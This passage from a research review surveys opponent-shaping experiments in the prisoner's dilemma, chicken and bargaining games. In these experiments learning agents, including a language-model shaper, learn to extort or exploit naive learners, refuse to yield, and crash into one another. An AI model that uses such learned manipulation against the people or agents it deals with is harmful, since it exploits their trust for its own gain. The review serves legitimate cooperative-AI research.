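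The test used Press and Dyson's payoffs, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Both agents began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the last of 50 episodes, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner averaged 0.90.

As a control, the researchers took the policy that DUOS had reached by the end of each lifetime and held it fixed from the first episode. The same naive learners, with the same starting policies, then learned against it for 50 episodes. The results for the last episode were:

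| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final policy, fixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's points per round | 4.39 | 1.37 |

In both cases, the learner faces the same policy in the last episode, and the only difference is what it faced before. If the final policy had been an effective extortion strategy, it alone would have made the learner cooperate, as Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners do. The pressure must therefore come from the sequence of policies that DUOS plays before the final one. The control doesn't rule out that one of those earlier policies, held fixed, would also have worked.

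Although its policy changes, DUOS is still committed in its learning rule, which stays frozen during the test whatever the naive learner does.

A shaper must track how far its opponent's learning has progressed to time its own changes of policy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory that help with this. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it to reward or punish recent moves. Context covers earlier episodes and shows how the opponent's policy is changing. M-FOS tracks both with two separate networks. The paper's own method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that carries its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a lifetime.

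In a prisoner's dilemma with episodes of limited length, Shaper averaged −0.1 per round and left the naive learner with −2.8, close to the worst possible score of −3. M-FOS averaged −0.6 in the same test, and the Good Shepherd's method, which has almost no memory, averaged −1.0.

Khan and colleagues then had the naive learner stop learning after two episodes, without warning. Shaper averaged −0.8 in this test, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. Shaper defected once the learner's policy stopped changing, whether that policy was to cooperate or defect. Rewarding cooperation makes sense only while it can still affect what the opponent learns. In matching pennies with episodes of two rounds, clearing the memory after each episode removed all of Shaper's advantage. With episodes of 100 rounds it made no difference, because Shaper could learn enough about the opponent's current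 policy within a single episode.

### Larger games

Shaping is harder to measure in games where cooperating takes more than one move. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS scored 44 points against an ordinary PPO learner, which lost 25. M-FOS had no access to the opponent's policy in this game and relied on the record of play.

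Khan and colleagues found that such scores can be misleading. Late in training, the shaper is experienced but each new opponent is a beginner. The shaper can take all the coins before the beginner reaches them, which leaves the beginner with nothing to learn from. The Good Shepherd's method also did slightly better than Shaper in the Coin Game, even though it has almost no memory. The method seems to need little memory because the positions of players and coins often show what the players have just done. DUOS learned no shaping in this game. Its rule became almost exactly an ordinary policy-gradient update, perhaps because the form of the rule for this game could only scale such updates down or reverse them.

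In a larger grid game called IPD in the Matrix, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then fire a beam at each other to play a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's chance of cooperating is the share of cooperate coins among those it holds. The results per episode against a naive learner were:

| Agent paired with the naive learner | Agent's reward | Naive learner's reward |
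|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| M-FOS (evolutionary training) | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd's method | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |

The naive learner earned far more with each of the three shapers than with another naive learner, and it earned more than two of the shapers did. Shaper raised the learner's earnings by collecting almost every coin during the first 20 episodes, especially the defect coins. The learner could then find only cooperate coins, earned rewards while holding them, and learned to keep collecting them. Shaper influenced the learner by limiting what the learner could do, without threats or extortion. Training on the objective that produced exploitation in the simple prisoner's dilemma therefore produced a large gain for both sides here.

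### Language models as shaper and victim

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports a similar experiment with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. In each round, each model receives a prompt with the payoffs and the last joint move, and replies with a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner updates its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode. The shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, updates only after five episodes, based on its total reward from all of them. Its prompt also includes a running count of each joint outcome over those five episodes, which serves the same purpose as Shaper's memory.

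In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector earns 4 and the lone cooperator 0. Two naive learners ended up defecting, for 1 point each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper must have defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96 percent of rounds to produce a gap that large. A pure extortioner can't average more than about 3.67, because it must leave its victim at least 1 point.

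The shaper's cooperation fell in three phases during training. It first dropped sharply from a high rate, then leveled off at a rate that was enough to keep the learner cooperating. This middle phase resembles extortion, since the learner still gained something by cooperating. In the last phase, the shaper slowly withdrew that reward until it hardly ever cooperated, but the learner kept cooperating. One likely reason is that a learner that almost never defects has few chances to discover that defecting would score higher. The final scores come from games played after training ended, so they don't show how long the learner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

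Several controls support the result:

- **Extra information.** When one of two naive learners also received a count of outcomes in the current episode, both still ended up with 1 point. Its count restarted with every episode, however, so this doesn't test the shaper's longer memory on its own.
- **Different starting policies.** By changing the letters that stood for the two moves, the researchers could make the learner start out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. The shaper got at least 3.95 in each case, but it had to cooperate for longer with learners that started out less cooperative.
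- **Different prompts.** The shaper got 3.50 when the prompt gave the payoffs as a table and 3.99 when it listed the moves in reverse order. With the reversed prompt, both models cooperated almost all the time at first, and the researchers had to add a bonus for trying both moves, because in some runs neither policy changed without it.

None of these controls separates shaping from slow learning. In the main experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and a slow learner can gain an advantage simply because its policy changes slowly. With the reversed prompt, the shaper did just as well with a rate a little under half the learner's, so a tenfold gap isn't necessary. But the researchers never gave both agents the same rate in the prisoner's dilemma. They also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each experiment, partly because results under the default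 settings varied widely between runs.

The same method can lead a learner toward cooperation. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, the pair learned to cooperate. The naive learner, whose payoffs had not changed, averaged 2.86 points, compared with 1 point when paired with another naive learner.

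### Practiced shapers and victims that never resist

These experiments show that an agent can gain by steering an opponent that adapts, and that it can learn to do so through training. They therefore support conditions (a) and (b), although some of the gain comes from changing policy at the right time rather than from being unresponsive. The training also gives the shaper a large advantage over a naive learner, because researchers scored the shaper over many of its opponent's updates.

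The shapers also practiced extensively against the kind of opponent they would face. In the replication of M-FOS, the shaper trained for 1,024 updates with 4,096 lifetimes each, so it had played against about 4.2 million naive learners before its test. ShapeLLM's shapers needed fewer opponents, but the researchers tested each one on the same learner it had trained with.

What a shaper learns from one kind of opponent may not work on another. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports a tournament in which M-FOS, trained only on naive learners, earned 3.88 points a round against a naive learner. Against a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy from observed moves, M-FOS earned 1.66 and LOLA earned 1.53, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS exploited LOLA only after training against it.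 DUOS did pass a milder test in its tournament, against naive learners that took larger learning steps than any it had met in training.

The victims were also unusually easy to exploit. DUOS's victim averaged 0.90 points a round, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. The victims of M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM also earned less than they could have guaranteed themselves. A no-regret learner would not have stayed below its guaranteed payoff. None of the victims could recognize that it was being exploited, hold out for better terms or switch to another learning rule.

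In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent could have resisted DUOS with a strategy as simple as tit-for-tat. DUOS's designers trained new opponents to earn as much as possible against it and let them see its current policy before each episode, yet these opponents earned only about 0.08 points a round more than tit-for-tat did. A naive learner can't stick to tit-for-tat, because its own updates keep changing its policy.

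## Experiments with two shapers in chicken and bargaining games

Chicken is a demanding test for two shapers because each, unlike a naive learner, is trying to make the other give in.

### A crash that costs 100 points

Lu and colleagues ran M-FOS, LOLA and naive learners on a harsh version of chicken. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. In a crash, each loses 100. The game repeats, the drivers use memory-one policies that start out random, and each pairing lasts for 100 policy updates. The average scores per round were:

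| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, naive learner | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS, naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS with a learned first policy, LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The two drivers' scores add up to −200 if they crash and 0 otherwise, so the crash rate can be calculated from the scores. A LOLA agent playing a naive learner hardly ever crashed, but two LOLA agents crashed in about 86 percent of rounds. Lu and colleagues observed that after a single update, LOLA usually starts driving straight, and they infer from the crashes that it keeps doing so whether or not its opponent swerves.

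The size of the penalty helps explain this. In a single round where the two drivers swerve with probabilities p and q, the first driver's naive gradient is 99 − 100q, which favors swerving unless the other driver swerves more than 99 percent of the time. LOLA's shaping term is −100η(101 − 100p), which always favors going straight. If neither driver ever swerves, the naive gradient is 99 and the shaping term is −10,100η. With a look-ahead rate η above about 0.01, LOLA therefore keeps going straight even though a crash is certain, and the anticipation term pushes it further in the same direction.

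The naive term grows in proportion to the crash penalty, while the shaping term grows roughly with its square, because a larger penalty both increases what LOLA gains when the other driver swerves and makes a naive driver swerve sooner. A larger penalty can therefore make LOLA more aggressive. These numbers only illustrate the tendency, since the agents in the real experiment play the game repeatedly and adjust log-odds. Adjusting log-odds also makes it hard for the agents to stop crashing, because a policy that almost never swerves barely changes with each step.

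LOLA clearly meets conditions (a) and (c) here. By refusing to yield, it earns nearly the maximum payoff against a learner that adapts, and two LOLA agents do far worse than two naive learners. Condition (b) is more doubtful because, although training produced the policy of going straight, Foerster and colleagues wrote the shaping term by hand, including its assumption that the other driver is naive.

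### Choosing before the opponent's first update

M-FOS normally starts each lifetime with a random policy and can choose its own only after that. By the time it could do so against LOLA, LOLA was already heading straight, so M-FOS learned to swerve and averaged −0.94 a round. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, its average rose by 1.44 points to 0.5, and LOLA's fell by 2.37 to −1.5.

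These scores could be explained by M-FOS losing heavily from crashes in the first episode, then gaining because LOLA swerves in the other 99. If M-FOS always goes straight in the first episode while LOLA's random policy swerves half the time, they crash in half of the rounds, so M-FOS averages −49.5 for that episode and LOLA −50.5. If LOLA then always swerves while M-FOS keeps going straight, M-FOS averages 0.495 over the lifetime and LOLA −1.495, which match the published figures after rounding.

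A naive learner with a pre-trained starting policy also did better against LOLA, averaging −0.42, compared with −0.97 for a naive learner that started at random. Lu and colleagues explain that a well-chosen starting policy keeps LOLA from going straight immediately after its first update.

These results are direct evidence for condition (d), since the researchers changed when an agent could choose and the reward moved to the agent that chose earlier. However, M-FOS also had the advantage of having trained against LOLA, so it had learned how LOLA responds to an opponent that is already going straight. LOLA had no comparable practice and could not choose its own opening policy.

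### Drivers that can predict each other

Schelling's commitments work only if the other side can see them. Hutter built this visibility into the game by letting each agent predict how the other will play against it. An agent's policy consists of four probabilities: the chance that it makes a prediction, and its chances of swerving after making no prediction, predicting a swerve, or predicting that the other will go straight. Each agent has to act without a prediction at least one time in 1,000, because otherwise the two could go on predicting each other's predictions forever. The agents play a single round, update their policies, and repeat this 1,000 times. Hutter ran each combination of settings 100 times.

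In the prisoner's dilemma, this transparency worked very well when the agents were shapers. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 30, and mutual defection gave each 10. Two LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 29.8, and an agent gained nothing by having a higher rate than its opponent. Naive learners defected. Even when Hutter started them close to a policy of copying the predicted move, their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates.

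Chicken was much harder. Each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. With two naive learners, chance differences at the start again decide which one wins, and each averages 20. Shapers can influence the outcome through their look-ahead rates. When one LOLA driver had a rate of 3 and the other a rate of 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the second 9.8. With SOS, the driver with the lower rate got 0.

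The winning SOS driver learned to stop making predictions and go straight regardless. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since the other driver can see the commitment and yields. Because training produced this unconditional commitment, it is stronger evidence for condition (b) than a policy someone fixed by hand.

When both drivers had the same look-ahead rate, the outcome depended on how their updates were calculated. With exact LOLA, mutual swerving was the most likely outcome at some intermediate rates. With exact SOS, results never differed significantly from those of naive learners. But with the first-order approximations that Foerster, Letcher and their colleagues originally proposed, high look-ahead rates led both drivers to go straight, the worst outcome for each.

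SOS fails here because it inherits LookAhead's errors. When both drivers are going straight, the naive gradient pushes each one toward swerving, but at a high look-ahead rate the LookAhead gradient may not, because it is computed on the assumption that the other driver will swerve first. The approximation probably makes this worse because it extrapolates the other driver's current gradient linearly, however large the assumed step.

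Hutter found more mutual swerving in repeated chicken with memory-one policies than in the single-round version, over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

### What the principals would choose

Hutter also asked which agents principals would choose to deploy. The table below shows the average final payoff in chicken for a LOLA driver with the look-ahead rate on the left, playing against one with the rate at the top.

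| | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 is the best choice, or within the margin of error of the best, whatever the other principal picks. If both pick it, each can expect about 21, roughly what naive learners would earn and well below the 30 for mutual swerving. This is an average over unequal outcomes, because in most runs one driver wins and the other gives way, with chance deciding which.

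In this table, raising the look-ahead rate helps a driver only up to a point. A driver with a rate of 10 gets almost nothing against a driver with a rate of 1 or 3. Hutter attributes this to bad forecasts, because a very high rate projects the opponent's current gradient too far ahead. Competing principals therefore stop at an intermediate rate, where both do about as well as they would have with naive learners. This result is milder than the commitment race that Kokotajlo feared, though Hutter compared only a few look-ahead rates and gave every agent the same actual learning rate.

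In the tandem game, competition between principals makes both worse off. LOLA earned more than SOS whichever algorithm the other principal chose, but two LOLA agents earned less than two SOS agents. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects principals who compete without coordinating to choose LOLA. This outcome doesn't require any agent to learn to commit, because the principals' incentives favor the more arrogant algorithm before training begins.

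### A tournament of trained shapers

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* ran a chicken tournament among seven kinds of agent, using the milder payoffs introduced at the start, where a crash gives both drivers 0. M-FOS and Shaper had trained on chicken, but only against naive learners. DUOS used the update rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Each pairing lasted 50 episodes of 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it many times.

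The table shows the average points per round that the agent on the left earned against the agent at the top. The last column averages over all six opponents, including two not shown: POLA-OM*, a relative of LOLA, and Reciprocator, which receives extra rewards tied to its opponent's returns. The LOLA agent estimated its opponent's policy from observed moves.

| | M-FOS | Shaper | LOLA | DUOS | Naive learner | All opponents |
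|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 3.91 | 1.34 |
| Shaper | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.92 | 1.35 |
| LOLA | 0.11 | 0.06 | – | 2.54 | 3.18 | 1.49 |
| DUOS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2.44 | – | 3.51 | 1.52 |
| Naive learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 1.74 | – | 1.53 |

M-FOS and Shaper went straight, which earned them almost the full 4 points against the naive learner. Against each other, they earned a combined 0.32 points a round. Any outcome other than a crash gives the pair at least 5 points, so they must have crashed in at least 93 percent of rounds. DUOS did not yield to either of them and crashed in more than 90 percent of rounds against each.

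These scores are close to the idealized ones in the game between principals, where a committed agent gets 4 against a learner's 1 and two committed agents each get 0. Training against naive learners produced an agent that behaves very nearly like a driver who always goes straight, and two of these agents do as badly against each other as the theory predicts.

The paper scores entrants from 0 for the lowest average to 1 for the highest. M-FOS gets 0.000, POLA-OM* 0.005, Shaper 0.032 and the naive learner 0.868. These figures exaggerate the penalty for stubbornness, since the averages range only from 1.34 to 1.56. M-FOS and Shaper lost payoff in crashes but won most of it back against the naive learner and Reciprocator.

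The ranking also depends on which other agents take part. Before Shaper joined, DUOS ranked first and the naive learner fourth. After Shaper added another unyielding agent, DUOS dropped to third and the naive learner rose to second. Going straight is most rewarding when few others do it, as game theory predicts for chicken.

When agents played copies of themselves, Shaper scored 0.000 and M-FOS 0.073 on a similar scale, the two lowest results, while the naive learner scored 0.848 and DUOS 1.000. The researchers suggest that M-FOS and Shaper learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. Such a partner always gives way in the end, so a shaper loses little by going straight during training. These agents learned to be unyielding from reward alone. The tournament therefore supports conditions (a), (b) and (c) for M-FOS and Shaper. It provides no evidence on condition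 (d) because it did not vary which agent moved first.

DUOS's failure to yield needs a different explanation. It trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects, and it may have carried that reply over to chicken, where it causes a crash. A DUOS rule trained on chicken itself did yield to M-FOS and earned 0.98 points a round against it, compared with 0.11 for the original rule.

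The researchers trained a new opponent to exploit each rule and found that yielding made a rule easier to exploit. The exploiter earned 0.885 points a round more than tit-for-tat would have against the rule trained on chicken, but only 0.02 more against the original rule. Refusing to yield lowered DUOS's score against M-FOS by about 0.87 points a round, but left an exploiter almost nothing to gain. Yielding also rewarded the agents that had gone straight. In the field without Shaper, replacing the original rule with the one trained on chicken raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. DUOS's average rose from 1.81 to 2.10, but it fell from first place to third.

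### Two ideas of a fair agreement

Agents that don't seek to dominate can also become unyielding because they disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo gives the example of two systems that punish "bullying" by incompatible standards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this on a small scale with trained agents.

They consider principals who train their agents separately and then deploy them together. In their simplest game, two players each choose between two concerts. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, neither gets anything. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player, and choosing by a coin toss that both can see maximizes the product of their expected payoffs. Each option follows from an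 impartial principle, so the players can disagree even if both are trying to be fair.

Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA and others with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a more explicit method. An amTFT agent learns a cooperative pair of policies that maximizes a chosen measure of welfare, and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward. It cooperates until it detects a deviation, then punishes for a while. The researchers compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs.

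In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated, because these games have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents used the same measure of welfare and sharply when they used different ones. LOLA agents have no explicit measure of welfare, but in the concert game different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from those runs failed to meet when paired. Each had learned a convention from its training partner and could not adjust after training ended.

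In a second game, such a disagreement can set off punishment. Two players on a grid can step onto a "cooperation coin" together, which rewards both but favors one. Each can also take a "disagreement coin" of its own color. The players maximize their total reward by always taking the cooperation coin, but an agent that dislikes inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take its disagreement coin. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of amTFT agents from 0, if cooperation failed, to 1, if the outcome was ideal by at least one of the two standards.

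A pair with different standards scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed, probably because the standards conflict only when each player holds the one that favors itself. The disadvantaged player then takes what is fair compensation under its own standard, and the other player treats this as defection and punishes it. If each player holds the standard that favors the other, neither does anything the other would punish.

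To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues made agents flexible by giving them a list of acceptable standards. If a flexible agent detects that its opponent is following another standard on the list, it picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behavior that fits no standard on the list. In the role assignment that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was, and making both flexible raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

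But the flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either standard and its opponent accepts only one, they settle on the opponent's standard. In the concert game, a first player that insists on Bach gets 4 against a flexible opponent, and a second player that insists on Stravinsky gets 2 instead of 1. If both insist, they get nothing. The principals choose between a long list of accepted standards and a short one when they design their agents, and this choice has the same structure as chicken.

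Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff doesn't depend on their particular method. Suppose two standards each support an equilibrium, and each player follows its part of a different one. Neither player can then earn more than it would by giving in to the other's standard, because otherwise the other's equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. A policy that does better than this against many different opponents has to make concessions that some opponent can exploit. They also show that the outcome can be much worse than this limit. If both standards include permanent punishment for deviations, the players can end up punishing each other forever for breaking rules they never adopted.

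The commitments in these experiments came mostly from the designers, who chose the standards and programmed amTFT to punish. Only the LOLA agents in the concert game learned incompatible demands through training alone. But the results with flexible agents provide evidence for the second half of condition (d), since the less responsive of the two agents got the outcome it preferred.

### Why some pairs crash and others don't

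Several pairs of shapers avoided crashing. In Lu and colleagues' harsh version of chicken, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, so they crashed in about one round in 10,000. They had started training with naive learners and gradually moved to playing each other. In the milder version, DUOS averaged 2.92 points a round against other copies of DUOS, including copies from separate training runs, close to the 3 points each would get if both always swerved. Willi and colleagues report that COLA, whose agents account for each other's shaping, generally finds socially desirable outcomes in their test games.

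Both self-play results need careful interpretation. In the harsh version, the two agents' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, so a score near 0 could mean that both M-FOS agents swerved or that one of them always won. DUOS's training assigned two copies the average of their rewards, which gave them a common interest that competing principals would not share. A variant of DUOS that trained only with copies reached mutual swerving in chicken within 12 episodes, but it also trained on the averaged reward.

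The table puts the main results for pairs of shapers side by side.

| Pair | Payoff for yielding / crashing | What the agents assumed or trained with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA (Lu and colleagues) | −1 / −100 | Assumed a naive opponent | Crashed in 86% of rounds |
| M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | −1 / −100 | Trained with naive learners, then each other | Almost no crashes |
| Exact LOLA (Hutter) | 0 / −30 | Assumed a naive opponent | Usually one yielded or both swerved |
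| First-order LOLA at high look-ahead rates (Hutter) | 0 / −30 | Assumed a naive opponent | Both went straight |
| M-FOS and Shaper (DUOS tournament) | 1 / 0 | Trained only with naive learners | Crashed in at least 93% of rounds |
| DUOS (DUOS tournament) | 1 / 0 | Trained partly with copies, for a shared reward | Almost always swerved |

The size of the crash penalty does not explain the pattern. Pairs crashed constantly both when a crash scored 99 points lower than yielding and when it scored only 1 point lower. With the same harsh payoffs, LOLA pairs crashed while M-FOS pairs did not. Look-ahead rates explain part of the difference between Hutter's runs, since mutual crashes appeared only at high rates and only with the approximate updates. But M-FOS and Shaper also crashed, and they have no look-ahead rate.

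The agents' experience of each other fits the results better. The pairs that crashed most had either learned from naive opponents or used an update rule that assumed a naive opponent. Such an agent has never met, and does not expect, an opponent that keeps refusing to yield. M-FOS offers the closest to a direct comparison. It crashed after training only with naive learners but stopped crashing after training with another M-FOS agent. However, the two experiments also used different payoffs, and a 100-point crash penalty gives agents that train together a much stronger reason to learn to avoid crashing.

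Training with another shaper may also teach an agent to coordinate only with that partner. The two M-FOS agents in Lu and colleagues' self-play runs learned together, so one could have learned to give way because the other did not. If two agents from different runs had each learned to go straight, they could crash when they first met, just as Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents went to different concerts.

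## Experiments with two shapers in the prisoner's dilemma

Agents trained against naive opponents crash into each other in chicken and learn to extort in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two extortioners with fixed strategies also do badly against each other, but if both keep learning while they play, they often end up cooperating.

### Two extortioners, fixed and learning

Suppose that X enforces an extortion factor of a and Y enforces a factor of b, with Press and Dyson's payoffs. Their long-run scores must then satisfy both

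s_X − 1 = a(s_Y − 1) and s_Y − 1 = b(s_X − 1).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − ab)(s_X − 1) = 0. If a and b are both above 1, ab can't equal 1, so s_X and s_Y must both be 1. Each player insists on the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, so both demands can be met only when neither player gains anything.

If two copies of the factor-3 strategy derived earlier, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), play each other and both start by cooperating, they reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average and stay there.

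Shapers trained only against naive learners come close to this stalemate. The tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* included four such methods: M-FOS, a variant of M-FOS that reads the record of play, Shaper, and a reconstruction of a method described below. In all six pairings among them, each agent averaged between 1.04 and 1.42 points a round, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each agent 3.

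The stalemate lasts only as long as the strategies stay fixed. Suppose the two copies are stuck in mutual defection and Y tries cooperating once. Y loses a point in that round, but X sometimes responds by cooperating, and a stretch of partial cooperation follows before both return to defecting. Overall, Y gains 3.25 points on average and X gains 9.75, the three-to-one ratio that X's strategy enforces. Because Y gains, its naive gradient points toward a higher probability of cooperating after mutual defection, and by symmetry so does X's. If both players raise this probability from zero to one in ten and change nothing else, each player's average payoff rises from 1 point a round to about 1.73.

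Tit-for-tat is the limiting case of extortion. For a general factor a, the extortion strategy is

(1 − 2φ(a − 1), 1 − φ(4a + 1), φ(a + 4), 0).

With a = 1 and φ = 1/5 this becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), which copies the opponent's last move. When both factors are 1, the two equations above only require equal scores, and mutual cooperation satisfies them. Two extortioners can therefore escape the stalemate by lowering their demands to an equal split, and still be able to punish.

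### A curriculum that starts with naive opponents

Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, which was the first sign that mutual shaping could lead to cooperation. When Lu and colleagues repeated the pairing, the agents averaged −1.09 each, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation in their version of the game.

M-FOS reached the same result with a training curriculum. If two M-FOS agents simply train together, each treats the other as part of its environment, and Lu and colleagues warn that the outcome then depends heavily on where the agents start. They therefore trained M-FOS only against naive learners at first, then lowered the probability of meeting one slowly enough for the agents to stay close to their best play against the current mix of opponents, until the M-FOS agents played only each other. At the end, the agents averaged −1.01 per round, and their policies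 were close to tit-for-tat.

A later comparison suggests that the curriculum was responsible for M-FOS's high scores against copies of itself. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* scores play between copies on a 0-to-1 scale. M-FOS trained only on naive learners scored 0.005 on this scale in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS trained with the curriculum averaged 2.988 points a round out of a possible 3, which is 1.028 on the same scale. The curriculum was less reliable in the Coin Game, where the original code reached the researchers' target in only one of three runs.

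### Why the naive learners have to stay

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) analyzed this process. They call shapers "learning-aware" agents. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

The first experiments used memory-one policies and exact gradients, and scored a fixed policy over a naive learner's whole training, as in the Good Shepherd experiments. Even a shaper that began by defecting learned to make the naive learner cooperate on unequal terms. Press and Dyson's extortion formula fitted the learned policies well but random policies poorly.

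When two of these extortioners trained against each other, both became cooperative. Each agent followed the ordinary naive gradient and treated the other's current policy as fixed, so neither needed foresight to move from extortion to cooperation. Each agent's extortion policy rewarded the other for cooperating, so naive learning led both to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues offer this as the reason the M-FOS curriculum works.

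A group of only shapers never escaped mutual defection, because shapers that meet only each other are in effect naive learners. A mixed group of shapers and naive learners reached cooperation, because games against naive learners moved the shapers from defection toward extortion, and games against other shapers moved them from extortion toward cooperation.

The first of these pulls acts on a single probability in the policy. An agent that always defects can improve only by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. This helps against a naive learner, because the learner will cooperate more often after its next update. Always defecting is therefore not an equilibrium in the mixed group. Shapers that started out always defecting first learned to exploit the naive learners. They began cooperating with each other later and quite suddenly, because exploiting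 a naive learner gives an agent no reason to cooperate in the opening round.

Strict tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Shapers that started with it gradually adopted policies that made naive learners cooperate sooner, but the shapers still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains why looking further ahead can hurt LOLA, which can predict several naive updates by its opponent instead of one. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked many ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's actual policy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still resembles the extortioner that LOLA is playing, so LOLA also learns how to respond to an extortioner. After twenty, the learner gives in to extortion, and LOLA learns only to extort.

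To check this, the researchers froze a LOLA policy trained with 20 imagined updates and had a new naive learner play against it. The policy extorted the learner, so it was not simply always defecting. When they added the naive gradient back into LOLA's update, agents that looked far ahead did better together. Looking further ahead makes an agent better at extortion but worse at playing with agents like itself, much as high look-ahead rates do in the tandem game.

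### Crediting a move for what it teaches

In larger games, researchers can't compute these gradients exactly and have to estimate them from sampled play. Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) to do this without second derivatives or the opponent's parameters. It corrects an error in how earlier methods assigned credit to individual moves.

A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and then makes one update from all of them. A shaper's move in one game affects the rest of that game directly. Through the learner's update, it also slightly affects every later game in the batch. COALA-PG therefore weights each move by

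(1/B) × (the remaining reward in that game's current episode + the total reward in later episodes of all B games)

M-FOS leaves out the first 1/B, which makes current rewards count B times too much. Larger batches therefore make it harder for M-FOS to learn generous moves that would increase the shaper's total reward. As an invented example, suppose B is 16 and a generous move lowers the shaper's current reward by 1 point but raises its later reward by 0.2 points in each of the 16 games. The correct weight is −1/16 + 0.2, or about 0.14, so training should favor the move. The M-FOS formula gives −1 + 0.2, or −0.8, so training discourages it.

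The error changed what agents learned in experiments. Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks that remembered 20 episodes of 10 rounds each, with batches of 16 games. Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents encouraged cooperation early on and exploited it toward the end, while agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. The researchers then trained a group of four shapers. Each met a naive learner three quarters of the time and another shaper otherwise, without being told which it was facing. COALA-PG shapers extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, while shapers trained with the M-FOS rule all defected. When the researchers removed the naive learners, COALA-PG also failed to produce cooperation.

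The results also held in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if a player cleans a polluted river, and either player can "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. Shapers trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more evenly than those trained with the other methods, and zapped each other less.

### Learning to adapt within a game

COALA-PG still needs two kinds of agent, one that updates often and one that observes those updates. Weis and colleagues removed this division. As described earlier, their sequence models can adapt to an opponent within an episode, which lets another agent learn to extort them. In the main experiment, each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against fixed, randomly drawn memory-one strategies. The agents again had no label identifying their opponent.

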